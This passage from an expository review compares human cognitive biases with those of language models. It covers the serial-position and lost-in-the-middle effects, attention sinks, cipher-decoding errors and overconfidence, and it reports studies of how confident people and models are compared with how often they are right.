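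Moore's theory suggests a remedy. If neglect is the cause, thinking about what one doesn't know should reduce overconfidence. Michael and colleagues cite research in which this worked for people, and they suggest that it might help models too. Raters who like assured answers could also have made language models overconfident, as the experiments with reward models suggest, and the effects of the two causes would add up.

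### Forgetting what is unlikely to be needed

The psychologist John Anderson, working with Robert Milson, Lael Schooler and others, made a similar argument about memory. Searching memory takes time and effort, so it makes sense to look first for whatever is most likely to be useful. If *p* is the chance that an item is needed now, *G* is the gain from finding it, and *C* is the cost of looking, a sensible memory keeps looking as long as

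p × G > C

Most people are more likely to need the name of someone they met this morning than of someone they met once last year. Anderson and colleagues measured how the chance that a piece of information will be needed changes with time in news articles, emails and social media posts, and found that it follows much the same curve as human forgetting. On this account, forgetting is a reasonable response to a world in which old information usually stops being useful. This would also explain why Ebbinghaus's forgetting levelled off, if syllables unused for two days are about as unlikely to come up again as those unused for twenty.

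Language models face a similar problem when they predict text. The next word usually depends most on the last few sentences, but sometimes it depends on a name from the first page. In *Lost in the Middle*, Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025) suggested that these two demands together could explain why models often use information from the middle of a long text less well than information from either end.

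They tested this by training models from scratch on lists of 64 random nouns, so the models had never processed a sentence of human writing. The models used the architectures of GPT-2 (in two sizes) and Llama 3.2 1B. Each trained on 100,000 lists, and the researchers varied only what the model had to recall. One task was to produce the whole list in any order, another was to produce only the last one to seven words, and a third combined the two.

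| Task | Demand | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Whole list | Equal for every word | Almost perfect recall, starting from the first word |
| Last few words | Only the end of the list | Better recall towards the end |
| Both | Equal, plus extra at the end | GPT-2 models recalled the middle worst; Llama recalled nearly everything |

GPT-2 models trained on both tasks produced results with the same shape as the human serial position curve. They can't have learned this from people, because random nouns contain no trace of human memory. The same shape appeared when the models had to fill in gaps in lists of symbols, which is closer to ordinary pretraining. This is much better evidence for convergence than the hard-easy effect is, because the researchers changed the suspected cause and the pattern changed with it.

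Good recall at the beginning of the list is more interesting than good recall at the end, because the training tasks asked for the last words more often but did not favour the first ones. Salvatore and colleagues traced the advantage for the first words to the design of the models. A recurrent network, an older design that also processes words in order, showed a strong advantage for the beginning when it was trained to recall whole lists. T5, whose encoder can use the words on both sides of each word, showed none. People also hear or read a list in order, so processing words in order may be another constraint they share with some models.

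But some of the explanation is specific to the machine. In many models, the first token attracts a large share of the attention regardless of its meaning, a pattern called an attention sink. Salvatore and colleagues disabled attention in the layers with the strongest sinks. This removed the advantage for the beginning of the list and made whole-list recall worse, but had no significant effect on recall of the last few words. The intervention also affected everything else those layers were doing, though disrupting attention to other positions caused only local damage. People have no obvious counterpart to an attention sink, so models and people may produce the same curve by different means in response to the same demands.

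Llama's results are evidence against the idea that the curve is optimal. Llama had the same tasks as the GPT-2 models and recalled almost the whole list, although it did begin from both ends. Neglecting the middle is therefore at best a good policy for a system that can't keep everything. This is still a version of the convergence view, but it makes the similarity between models and people depend on both having tight capacity limits, and those of language models keep changing.

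### A copying circuit and human recall

The models in that study faced the same problem as people and produced a similar curve. In *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024), Ji-An, Benna and colleagues looked for something closer to a shared mechanism. They studied induction heads, parts of a model's attention that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and make whatever followed it more likely to come next. If a text contains "light, cat, table, water" and later "light, cat", an induction head makes "table" more likely as the next word.

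People do something similar when they recall a list in any order they like. After recalling "cat", they tend to recall a word that was close to it in the list, and more often the one after it than the one before. A leading theory, the context maintenance and retrieval model (CMR), explains this by supposing that people store each word together with a slowly changing mental context. In simplified notation, the context *t* at word *i* is

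tᵢ = ρtᵢ₋₁ + βcᵢ

where *c* is the new context that the word brings with it, and β sets how much of it enters the mix. ρ sets how much of the old context remains. When β is 1, nothing carries over from one word to the next and CMR repeats the list in its exact order. With β at 0.7, neighbouring words share some context, so recalling one of them helps to bring back the others, and the theory skips about the list as people do.

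Ji-An and colleagues showed that the equations of CMR can be rewritten as a two-layer attention network with a kind of induction head. They then fitted CMR to the attention patterns of real heads in 12 models, including GPT-2, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. For the 20 strongest induction heads, the average fitting error was 0.11, compared with 1.0 for a bell-shaped curve with the same number of adjustable parameters. The fitted values of β were in the same range as people's. In the Pythia models, which come with saved copies from different stages of pretraining, β rose early in pretraining, while the models were quickly getting better at predicting repeated sequences.

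Ji-An and colleagues also removed the 10% of attention heads that fitted CMR best and measured how much the models still benefited from having more text. Most models benefited less than they did after losing the same number of randomly chosen heads. This shows that the heads matter but, as the researchers acknowledge, not that they matter because they resemble human memory. They also point out that other heads sometimes compensate for the missing ones.

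The match supports only a limited conclusion. The study compares models with CMR, a theory of human memory, and not directly with brains. The theory is also flexible enough to fit some heads that aren't induction heads, including one that attends most to earlier copies of the current token. Unlike the experiment with random nouns, this study can't rule out some influence from the text itself, because its models were trained on human text. The reason to expect convergence comes from the theory. When storage and retrieval are unreliable, linking each word to several neighbours improves recall, because a person who loses the next word can carry on from the one after it.

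### When the errors should shrink

The main objection to the convergence view is that it can explain almost any shared error after the fact. A theorist can explain why people remember the end of a list well by pointing out that recent information is useful, and why they remember the beginning well by pointing out that the task values every word equally. If people remembered the middle best, a theorist could probably find a task that made that sensible too. Psychologists have explained many other biases this way, including anchoring, which some regard as a sensible way to save mental effort. That explanation is hard to apply to a model that answers in a single step, because the model uses the same amount of computation with or without an anchor.

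Defenders can reply that the view also predicts when an error should shrink, since the hard-easy effect should weaken when there is less noise. Michael and colleagues asked models to guess how long people would live and to state their confidence in each guess. The correlation between confidence and the actual chance of being right was 0.94 in reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and 0.48 in the others. For every ten-point rise in difficulty, overconfidence rose by 1.7 points in the reasoning models and 7.3 points in the others. This fits the prediction, but the two results are closely related by arithmetic, because confidence that closely follows the true chance of being right can't show much of a hard-easy effect. A better test would add noise to one model's evidence about its own accuracy and change nothing else.

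For memory, the view predicts that the weakness in the middle should shrink when training makes the middle matter more. *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026) tracked Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B model as it trained further on long texts. At first, in texts of 16,000 to 64,000 tokens, the model gave the right answer much less probability when the relevant passage was between 30% and 80% of the way through. This gap became much smaller with more training. However, the training could simply have compensated for a flaw in the model's design, and almost any theory predicts that practice helps. The experiments with random nouns are harder to explain in these ways, because the same GPT-2 design, with the same kind of lists and the same amount of training, recalled the middle poorly under one set of demands and almost perfectly under another.

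## The view that the likeness is only on the surface

The models trained on random nouns recalled the first words well because of attention sinks, which people do not have. Some researchers think that most of the likeness between people and models is superficial in this way. A person and a model may give the same wrong answer, and may even get worse under the same conditions, but for different reasons, so anyone who reasons from human psychology will expect the wrong things of the model. Someone who pictured a model as having a decent human memory would expect it to lose track of a long list but manage a game of Hangman, whereas models usually handle the list well and do badly at Hangman.

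### Decoding a message into a more likely one

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) warned that tests designed for people tend to find only what models share with people. They proposed starting with the problem that shaped the system, as biologists do. For example, Clark's nutcracker, which buries thousands of seeds, does better on tests of spatial memory than the scrub jay, which depends much less on buried food. Language models were trained to predict the next word of internet text, so McCoy and colleagues expected probability to affect their performance even on tasks where it should make no difference.

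One such task is decoding a shift cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. A shift of 13 turns "Stay here!" into "Fgnl urer!". McCoy and colleagues took sentences from a news site, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" They made less probable versions by swapping in unlikely words ("Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?"), and the least probable ones by shuffling the words of those versions ("Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?"). GPT-4 correctly decoded 51% of the most probable sentences and 13% of the least probable.

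A person who can decode one of these sentences letter by letter can use the same method on all of them. Poor spelling doesn't explain the result either, because GPT-4 spelled 999 of 1,000 test words correctly. Its mistakes were also unlike those of a person decoding letter by letter. With a shift of 12, which is much rarer online than 13, it decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet".

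McCoy and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

The first factor on the right is how well a decoded sentence fits the coded one, and the second is how probable that sentence is as ordinary text. If a model applied the cipher perfectly, only one sentence would fit, and its probability as text wouldn't matter. But if the model applies the cipher roughly, several sentences fit to some extent. Suppose the right answer fits ten times better than a common phrase, but the common phrase is a thousand times more probable as text. The common phrase is then a hundred times more probable overall. People similarly misread smudged handwriting as the word they expected, but they don't have to guess at the letters of a clearly printed cipher.

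Training a model to reason reduces these errors without removing the pattern. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. It did far better than GPT-4 on the cipher, but the gap between the least and most probable sentences was no smaller, with accuracy of 47% on the former and 92% on the latter. It had little trouble with rare tasks unless they were hard. It formed acronyms from the second letters of words almost as accurately as from the first letters (99.9% against 100%), but used far more reasoning tokens for the second letters.

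Much stronger models have replaced o1-preview since September 2024. If they decode every sentence correctly, accuracy can no longer reveal any effect of probability, though the length of their reasoning still might.

### Why position matters before a model has learned anything

Language models' weaker use of information in the middle of a long text looks more human than their cipher errors, because it follows the same curve as people's recall of lists. But several parts of a model's design could produce that curve even without training.

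One is the causal mask, the rule that each token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it. Imagine a text of four tokens and a model that spreads its attention evenly. After the first layer, the last token contains equal amounts of information from all four. When it draws on the four tokens again in the second layer, all of them already contain information from the first token, but only the last contains information from the last.

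Real models also have residual connections, which add each layer's result to what a token already held instead of replacing it. These help the last token keep its own information. The final row of the table shows the result if half of each token's content carries over at every layer and half comes from attention.

| Influence on the last position | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
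| One layer, attention only | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Two layers, attention only | 52% | 27% | 15% | 6% |
| Two layers, with residual connections | 26% | 19% | 16% | 39% |

Two transformer layers are enough to give the beginning and end of a text more influence than the middle. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, proved that with attention alone, the first token's share of the influence approaches 100% as layers are added, which does not happen in real models. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, added residual connections and estimated their strength separately for each layer. Across 30 combinations of model and text, this brought the predicted influence of each position about 85% closer to the measured influence.

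Position encodings, which represent how far apart tokens are, also tend to favour the end of the text. One of them, ALiBi, subtracts *m* times the distance between two tokens from their attention score. If *m* is 0.05, the score of a token 100 places back drops by 5, which divides its weight by e⁵, or about 148. Another, RoPE, rotates the query and key by an angle that depends on position, and also tends to weaken attention to distant tokens.

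Attention sinks arise because attention weights must sum to one, even when a query matches nothing useful. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found that the first token's key points in nearly the same direction as the queries, while its value is small, so the attention it receives adds little to the layer's output. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) argue that sinks are useful because they keep the layers from mixing tokens too much.

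Chowdhury (2026) isolated the effect of the design in *Lost in the Middle at Birth* by giving a 24-layer Qwen2 model random weights and measuring how strongly each of 2,048 positions influenced the last one. Positions near the start and end had far more influence than those in the middle, with or without RoPE. The model had not been trained on human writing or any task, so neither inheritance nor convergence can explain this curve. The trained version's curve had the same broad shape. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh, 2026) reports that in four trained models, each layer's pattern of influence was almost identical for ordinary text and scrambled words, with correlations above 0.99.

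But influence is not the same as recall, and Chowdhury does not equate them. Huan and Yuan (2026), in *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers*, showed that neither the causal mask nor residual connections alone force a U-shaped curve. GPT-2 models trained only to recall whole lists of nouns did so almost perfectly, including the middle, although they had the same mask and residual connections as the models that neglected the middle. The design seems to give models a tendency to neglect the middle, which training can strengthen or overcome. People show the same pattern, but this design cannot be the cause in their case.

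### How attention spreads over a long text

Length causes trouble of its own. Suppose one token is relevant, and its attention score is 5 points above that of every other token. Among *n* other tokens its weight is

w = e⁵ / (e⁵ + n)

With 1,000 other tokens, the relevant token gets 148 / 1,148 of the attention, or about 13%. With 100,000 others, it gets about 0.15%, even though it matches the query as well as before. To keep its 13%, its lead in score would have to grow from 5 points to about 9.6.

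Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, proved that this must eventually happen in any model with standard attention, because the spread between scores is limited. They also measured the spread between the highest and lowest scores in two of Google's Gemma models processing about 4,000 tokens of code. Each layer has several attention heads, which compute their own weights in parallel. The average spread across heads was 5.7 in the smaller model and 5.8 in the larger one, so a lead of 5 points is realistic for an ordinary head.

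Some heads have a wider spread than the ordinary ones. The widest in the smaller Gemma model was 14.8, and a token with that lead over all the others would keep about 96% of the attention even among 100,000 tokens. A model may need only a few such heads to find a passage. One layer can also gather information that makes the next layer's search easier. Even a token with a small weight can have more than a small effect. *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (2023) points out that a layer can discard whatever the irrelevant tokens contribute. The model can then scale up what remains, which comes from the relevant token.

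These defences have limits. In *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to pick out the document that answers a question. They then raised the number of documents from 500 to 10,000, or about a million tokens. The right document's share of the attention output in one important layer fell from 91% to 1%, and the model's accuracy collapsed with it. At 5,000 documents, at least one attention head in that layer still ranked the right document first for 33% of questions, but the model named it for only 19%.

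They then tried two remedies aimed at the suspected cause. One multiplied the attention scores by an amount that grows with the number of documents, and the other passed only the 256 most promising documents to the later layers. Together these raised accuracy at 10,000 documents from 0.2% to about 20%, roughly the level of a conventional search model built on the same base model. *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures* (2026) describes similar methods for language models in general. No one could apply either remedy to a person, although competition among many similar items does resemble interference in human memory.

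### Wrong answers that people would not give

Another way to test the likeness is to examine the mistakes models make in experiments designed to mislead people. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2024), in *(Ir)rationality and Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, gave seven models twelve reasoning tasks, including the Linda problem, and repeated each task ten times. They separated wrong answers that matched the usual human mistake from other wrong answers. The table converts their proportions into counts out of 120.

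| Model | Correct | Usual human mistake | Other mistake | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 97 | 5 | 18 | 0 |
| Claude 2 | 78 | 15 | 26 | 1 |
| Bard | 71 | 10 | 39 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 40 | 26 | 53 | 1 |
| Llama 2 13B | 29 | 4 | 84 | 3 |
| Llama 2 7B | 26 | 20 | 73 | 1 |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 0 | 46 | 50 |

Only 80 of the 419 wrong answers (19%) were the mistake people usually make. In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another to reveal a goat, and the contestant may then switch. People tend to believe that switching makes no difference. Llama 2 7B reached the same conclusion, but its explanation had the contestant losing by staying and winning by switching. Anyone who scored only the conclusion would have recorded a human bias. The models were also inconsistent, sometimes solving and sometimes failing a task on the same prompt.

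These models are from 2023, and the weakest of them may just have been bad at the tasks. People also make errors that don't match any named bias, and the study counted all such errors as unlike those of people. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi cite work by Hagendorff and colleagues in which OpenAI's models, as they grew larger, went from making odd errors to making typically human ones, and then to answering correctly. If other models follow the same pattern, models resemble people most at a middling level of ability.

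Models differ from people in both directions on memory tests. *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (2026) gave nine models memory tasks designed for people, and the models scored close to the maximum. To imitate people, the researchers built a version that had to answer from a small store, modelled on the roughly four items people can hold in working memory. Ordinary models don't need such a store, because the material stays in their context window.

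Results differ greatly when the material is not in the text. In *Language Models Do Not Have Human-Like Working Memory*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked 17 models to think of a whole number from 1 to 10 and keep it secret. The transcript continued with a reply confirming that the model had done so. From that point, the researchers asked 200 times whether the number was 1, 200 times whether it was 2, and so on. If a model had settled on a number and answered honestly, its rates of "yes" for the ten numbers should add up to 1. Seven models denied every number every time, so their totals were 0. One version of GPT-4o came close, at 1.085, but its total was 2.18 when the range was 1 to 3 and 0.005 when it was 1 to 40.

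When models did say yes, it was most often to 7, which people also favour. But a person who favours 7 has chosen a number, while these models were probably producing a likely answer to a question about 7, so the same bias has different causes.

A second test by Huang, Sun and colleagues is less convincing. They asked models to imagine an object and answer up to 250 questions about it, such as whether it was heavier than an elephant. GPT-4o contradicted itself in 173 of 200 conversations. But it still contradicted itself in 158 when every question named the object, so the lack of an object in memory cannot explain most of the failures.

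Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) proved in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* that a model cannot keep a secret if it works only from the visible conversation. Suppose the game so far fits both "cat" and "car", and the player guesses the letter T. The correct answer is yes if the secret word is "cat" and no if it is "car". The model's input is the same in both cases, so its probabilities of answering yes or no are also the same and cannot be right for both words.

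A model may choose a word in its hidden reasoning, but standard chat software discards that reasoning before the next turn. Baldelli and colleagues documented the resulting failure to keep to one word in ChatGPT with GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. When they gave models private notes that lasted from turn to turn, the models could keep to one word. In late 2026, *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It* reported that chat and voice assistants still could not host Bulls and Cows, a game of guessing the other player's secret number. The fix is a change to the software around the model, which suggests that the failure is unlike human forgetting.

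### Hallucination, confabulation or bullshit

Writers disagree about what to call models' false statements, and the rival terms suggest different causes. "Hallucination", researchers' usual term, means a plausible but false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. In medicine, a hallucination is a perception of something that isn't there, so the word suggests that a normally reliable process has broken down. That is misleading, because a model produces true and false statements by the same process, one token at a time.

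Critics of the word "hallucination" often prefer "confabulation", which neurologists use when patients with damaged memories fill the gaps with invented events and believe them. The term implies that the model lacks information, and the natural remedy is to supply it or to train the model to admit that it doesn't know. This explanation fits the three birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 gave for Adam Kalai but not the cipher errors, since the coded message contained everything the model needed.

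The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used "bullshit" to mean speech that is indifferent to the truth. Unlike a liar, who has to keep track of the truth to hide it, a bullshitter just wants to make an impression. In 2024 the philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argued that the word suits ChatGPT because it is designed to produce convincing text, not accurate text. On this account, more information will not be enough to fix the problem, and developers have to change what training rewards. The cipher results fit this account well, since the output was a probable sentence instead of the correct one.

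However, other evidence suggests that models are not completely indifferent to the truth. Michael and colleagues found that when reasoning models predicted how long people would live, their confidence closely matched their actual chance of being right. Post-training also often rewards correct answers, although the same grading can encourage guessing. Each word seems to suit some false statements better than others, and "hallucination" does little harm as a label if nobody treats it as an explanation.

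### Likeness at a higher level

Defenders of the comparison can accept all these differences in mechanism and still find it useful. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished between the problem a system solves, the procedure it follows, and the physical parts that carry out that procedure. Two systems can solve the same problem with different procedures and parts. A thermostat with a metal strip and one with a microchip both keep a room at 20 degrees, and both will overheat it if they are next to an open window in winter.

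McCoy and colleagues also start from the problem that a model has been shaped to solve. They expect a model's errors to look as if it calculated the two factors in Bayes' rule, without assuming that it does. The method comes partly from John Anderson, whose account of forgetting as a sensible response to the world supports the convergence view. Much of the disagreement is therefore about which problem has shaped language models. If it is predicting internet text, models should differ from people wherever that problem differs from the ones people face.

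*CogBias*, by Huang and colleagues, offers some evidence that models with different internals can behave similarly. The directions they associated with bias in Llama and Qwen were almost unrelated, with an average similarity of 0.01 on a scale where 1 means identical, yet subtracting them reduced bias at similar rates in both models. But separately trained networks have no common set of axes, so their directions would probably look unrelated even if they had the same effect. Subtracting random directions also worked nearly as well, and both systems were language models, so the result provides little evidence about people.

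A likeness at this level is useful only if it predicts something. The claim that people and models both fall back on what is probable when the evidence is unclear fits both smudged handwriting and GPT-4's cipher errors. It also suggests that a clearly printed message should solve the problem, as it would for a person who knew the cipher, but GPT-4 had a clear message and still made errors. Predicting this requires adding that the model applied the cipher only roughly, and that it did better with a shift of 13 because that shift is common on the internet.

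## Is the overconfidence of models like that of people?

Researchers can compare people and models directly on confidence, because both can answer the same questions and rate how sure they are of each answer. Several studies have done this since 2025, and their results seem to conflict. One found models several times more overconfident than people, while another found them slightly better calibrated. Much of the conflict comes from differences in the questions, the models and the way the studies asked for confidence.

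### Guessing when someone will die

Michael and colleagues found that eleven models were overconfident by nine points on average across six sets of questions: trivia, science, logic puzzles from the American law school entrance exam, reading passages from the SAT, ready-made answers for the model to rate, and a new test called LifeEval. The results varied widely. GPT-4o averaged 86% confidence on the logic puzzles but got 36% right, while OpenAI's reasoning model o3 averaged 76% confidence on the reading passages and got 98% right.

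Logic puzzles differ from reading passages in many ways besides difficulty, so LifeEval varies the difficulty of a single task. A typical question describes an American man who has lived to at least 25. The model has to guess his age at death and state the probability that the guess is within five years of the truth. Other versions set the margin at 1, 10 or 20 years, or change the person's sex or current age. No particular man is involved, so the researchers work out the true odds of each guess from US government life tables:

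true chance = Σᵢ Sᵢ × qᵢ

The sum runs over every age *i* within the margin. *Sᵢ* is the chance of living to that age, and *qᵢ* is the chance that someone who reaches it will die at it. Suppose a woman has reached 97 and has a 25% chance of dying at each age from then on. Her chance of dying is 25% at 97, about 19% at 98 (0.75 × 0.25) and about 14% at 99. A guess of 98 with a margin of one year therefore has a 58% chance of being right, which is the confidence a well-calibrated model would report.

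With a margin of one year, the hardest version, the models averaged 34.2% confidence, but their guesses had only a 9.6% chance of being right. With a margin of 20 years, the easiest version, they averaged 80.5% confidence, and their guesses had a 92.0% chance of being right. Between the two versions, the chance of being right rose by 82 points and confidence rose by 46.

The models guessed about equally well, which makes their confidence easy to compare. The best possible guesses would have been right 56.8% of the time, and ten of the eleven models came within four points of that. But average confidence ranged from 50% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 80% for Claude Haiku 3. The five reasoning models averaged 53.5% confidence, almost the same as their accuracy, while the six chat models averaged 66.5%. The reasoning models' confidence also followed the true odds much more closely. Claude Haiku 3 was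 about equally confident on every question, so its overconfidence rose by ten points for every ten-point rise in difficulty.

Some of this advantage may come from memory, because the life tables are public. Michael and colleagues had another model look for signs that a reply drew on specific values from the tables. It found strong signs in about 71% of replies from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and in none from GPT-4o or Claude Haiku 3. The hard-easy effect remained when the researchers kept only replies with no such signs, but that left 35 replies from Gemini 2.5 Pro. The two Claude reasoning models are better evidence that reasoning helps, because their replies showed almost no strong signs of recall and their calibration errors were 4 and 6 points, compared with 9 to 27 points for the chat models.

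The models also tended to give round numbers. Chat models gave a multiple of 5% in 91.4% of their replies, and reasoning models in 61.1%. A model that picked whole percentages at random would do so about 21% of the time, which is close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 18%. People round their probabilities in the same way. In the three models whose token confidence the researchers could read, fewer than 1% of those values were multiples of 5%. Noise in a model's judgement would not obviously produce round numbers, so the models probably learned to round from people's writing. But rounding affects how models report their confidence, and is only weak evidence of how they arrive at it.

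### People and models on the same questions

Michael and colleagues had no human participants, so their comparison with people relies on older research. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) asked people and models the same kind of question in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*. A program took facts from Wikidata, a database linked to Wikipedia, and used rules of logic to turn them into questions unlikely to appear in any training text. One rule negates a fact. If the database records that Haruki Murakami did not win the 2016 Nobel Prize in Literature, the program can ask whether he won it. Other rules chain several facts together.

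Five models answered 10,000 of these questions, and people recruited online each answered ten from a subset of 2,000. The models and the people also gave the probability that each answer was right. One-point discrepancies in the table come from rounding.

| | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 66% | 70% | 4 points |
| o1 | 73% | 95% | 22 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% | 86% | 23 points |
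| GPT-4o | 63% | 94% | 30 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 61% | 94% | 33 points |
| GPT-3.5 | 35% | 94% | 59 points |

At 100% confidence, people were right 81% of the time and GPT-4o about 80%. For each ten-point drop in confidence, people's accuracy fell by about 5 points and GPT-4o's by about 26, so at 90% confidence people were right about 76% of the time and GPT-4o about 54%. People chose 50% confidence, equivalent to guessing, for nearly 35% of their answers and were right on 54% of those.

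Sun and colleagues interpret this as the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know least about a subject are worst at recognising how little they know. A person asked about a Roman emperor may realise that they know hardly any Roman history. Sun and colleagues think a language model has no similar way to detect what its training left out.

But GPT-4o's confidence did contain information, since its answers at 90% were much less reliable than its answers at 100%. Its confidence varied only within a small part of the scale, and its accuracy changed more than twice as much. Random error in reporting can't explain this, because it makes accuracy change less than confidence, which is the pattern people showed. A likelier cause is something that pushes confidence in every answer towards the top of the scale, such as the reward models that Leng and colleagues tested, which gave higher scores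 to confident replies.

The questions may also have favoured people. The program that wrote them comes from a tool for catching language models in false statements, and psychologists know that trick questions make anyone look overconfident. People and models were unsure about different questions, with a correlation of only 0.08 between their average confidence in each question. The experiment therefore shows that people and models make the same kind of error, but not that they make it on the same questions.

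### Estimating a score before and after a task

Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, found that models did much better by comparison. They ran five studies in which people and chatbots predicted American football results, predicted Oscar winners, named sketches in a game like Pictionary, and answered questions about trivia and about life at an unnamed university. The results were mixed, and football was typical. People expected to get 58.7% of games right and got 60.6%. ChatGPT expected 67.1% and got 66.4%, while Google's Bard expected 65.7% and got 56.7%. Across the five studies, the chatbot's estimate of its score was closer than people's in 13 of 24 such comparisons, about as close in four, and further off in seven.

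In the last three studies, participants estimated their score before and after the main round. The table shows how far each estimate was above or below the actual score, as a percentage of the questions. Later studies used newer versions of some chatbots.

| | Sketches: before → after | Trivia: before → after | University: before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | +4 → +2 | −2 → −8 | +8 → +4 |
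| ChatGPT | +4 → +18 | +15 → +15 | +21 → +22 |
| Gemini | +46 → +67 | +22 → +30 | +4 → +12 |
| Claude Sonnet | – | −9 → −5 | −1 → +3 |
| Claude Haiku | – | +7 → +2 | +13 → +11 |

Gemini predicted that it would name about 10 of 20 sketches correctly. It named fewer than one in 20, and afterwards estimated that it had named 14. *AI Chatbots Overestimate Themselves, and Don’t Realize It*, Carnegie Mellon University's announcement of the study in Neuroscience News, reports that only people could adjust their expectations after a task.

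Claude Haiku's estimates also came closer to its real score in both of its studies. People lowered their estimates after all three tasks, but this didn't always make them more accurate. After the trivia round, they put their score at 9.7 out of 22, although random guessing would have given them 11. They may have learned something from how the task went, or they may just feel less sure of themselves after a string of hard questions. Their clearest improvement was on the sketches, where the average gap between their estimates and their scores fell from 2.95 sketches to 2.36.

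Neither the people nor the models received feedback during the main rounds, so the study tests whether they can judge how well they are doing from the task alone, not whether they learn from having mistakes pointed out. Cash and colleagues suggest that people can use the experience of answering, such as how quickly a name came to mind, and that models have no such experience.

People and chatbots were overconfident about the same things in some tasks but not in others. For the sketches, people's overconfidence about each word had a correlation of 0.91 with ChatGPT's. For the university questions, the correlations between people and the four chatbots ran from 0.51 to 0.67, and for trivia none was above 0.11. A sketch of an owl that looks like a cat will mislead people and chatbots alike, so the shared errors on sketches probably came from the drawings. Trivia depends more on what each participant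 knows. These correlations are the best evidence that models can be overconfident about the same things as people, as well as being overconfident in general, but they rest on 20 to 30 items per study. Also, running one chatbot 100 times is more like questioning one person 100 times than like questioning 100 people.

### Personas and answering first

A model's reported confidence can depend on whom it is pretending to be, as well as on its judgment about the answer. Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, told Llama 3 70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o to answer as an expert, a layman or a randomly chosen person. The models reported more confidence as experts and less as laymen, but their accuracy hardly changed. Llama and Claude also reported less confidence when playing a woman than when playing a man, and less when playing someone under 25 or over 55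 than someone in between. GPT-4o's confidence varied much less between these groups.

These differences look like stereotypes from human writing, which makes them fairly good evidence of inheritance. Xu and colleagues also treat the personas as a test of overplacement, but this is less convincing because a person in an overplacement experiment estimates someone else's score without having to role-play that person.

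The study's main finding is that models' confidence responds less to difficulty than people's does. GPT-4o's accuracy in physics fell from 72% on high-school questions to 43% on expert ones, while its calibration error rose from 21 to 43 points, roughly as expected if its confidence stayed near 90%. But the human figures come from Moore and Healy's 2008 work, whose questions were no longer available, so people and models took different tests. This limits the comparison, because how much confidence changes with difficulty depends partly on how easy it is to tell that a question is hard.

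Xu and colleagues also improved the models' estimates by asking for them separately from the answers, rather than together as they usually did. They showed the model ten questions and asked only how many it could answer correctly, then collected the answers separately. On expert physics questions, Claude 3 Sonnet's calibration error was 65 points when it answered ten questions and estimated its score in the same reply, and 17 points with the new method. The method also worked on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. When GPT-4o answered and rated itself together, it averaged 87% confidence and got 31% right. When it gave its estimate separately, it averaged 25% confidence and got 36% right. On some easy questions, the new method made the models underconfident.

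### Why the studies disagree

Answering seems to raise a model's confidence, which would help to explain why most of the chatbots in the study by Cash and colleagues gave higher estimates after a task than before it. Eight of the ten pairs of estimates in the table went up, although ChatGPT's moved only slightly on the trivia and university questions. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found that several leading models also grew more overconfident as they worked through the steps of longer tasks. People's confidence fell in all three of the before-and-after studies. Models and people therefore look more alike when researchers ask for confidence before a task than when they ask afterwards.

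The form of the reply also affects how overconfident a model appears. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) tested a model in situations where it should have been uncertain. The model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of cases when it used words, 27% when it could decline to answer, and 80% when it had to choose a number, usually the top of a scale that ended at 5. Sun and colleagues asked for a probability on each answer, while Cash and colleagues' results table uses estimates of a total score. These two methods might have given different levels of overconfidence even with the same models and questions.

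Studies differ on whether a model's stated confidence or its token confidence is more reliable. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* tested models on 2,487 questions from US medical exams. Their stated confidence was almost always above 80%, whether or not the answer was right. Their token confidence was also high, but it was more often spread over several options when the answer was wrong. Michael and colleagues, by contrast, found stated confidence slightly better calibrated than token confidence. Their models wrote out some reasoning first, and a model that has already written "the answer should be C" will then give C a very high probability, so its token confidence reflects that sentence more than any uncertainty about the question.

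The difference between a model's token confidence and its stated confidence can also depend on the language. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) tested seven models on exam questions in English and several African languages. In English, the two had about the same calibration error. In the African languages, the error was 43 points for token confidence and 56 for stated confidence. People's confidence might also be less accurate in a language they know less well, but the study did not test people.

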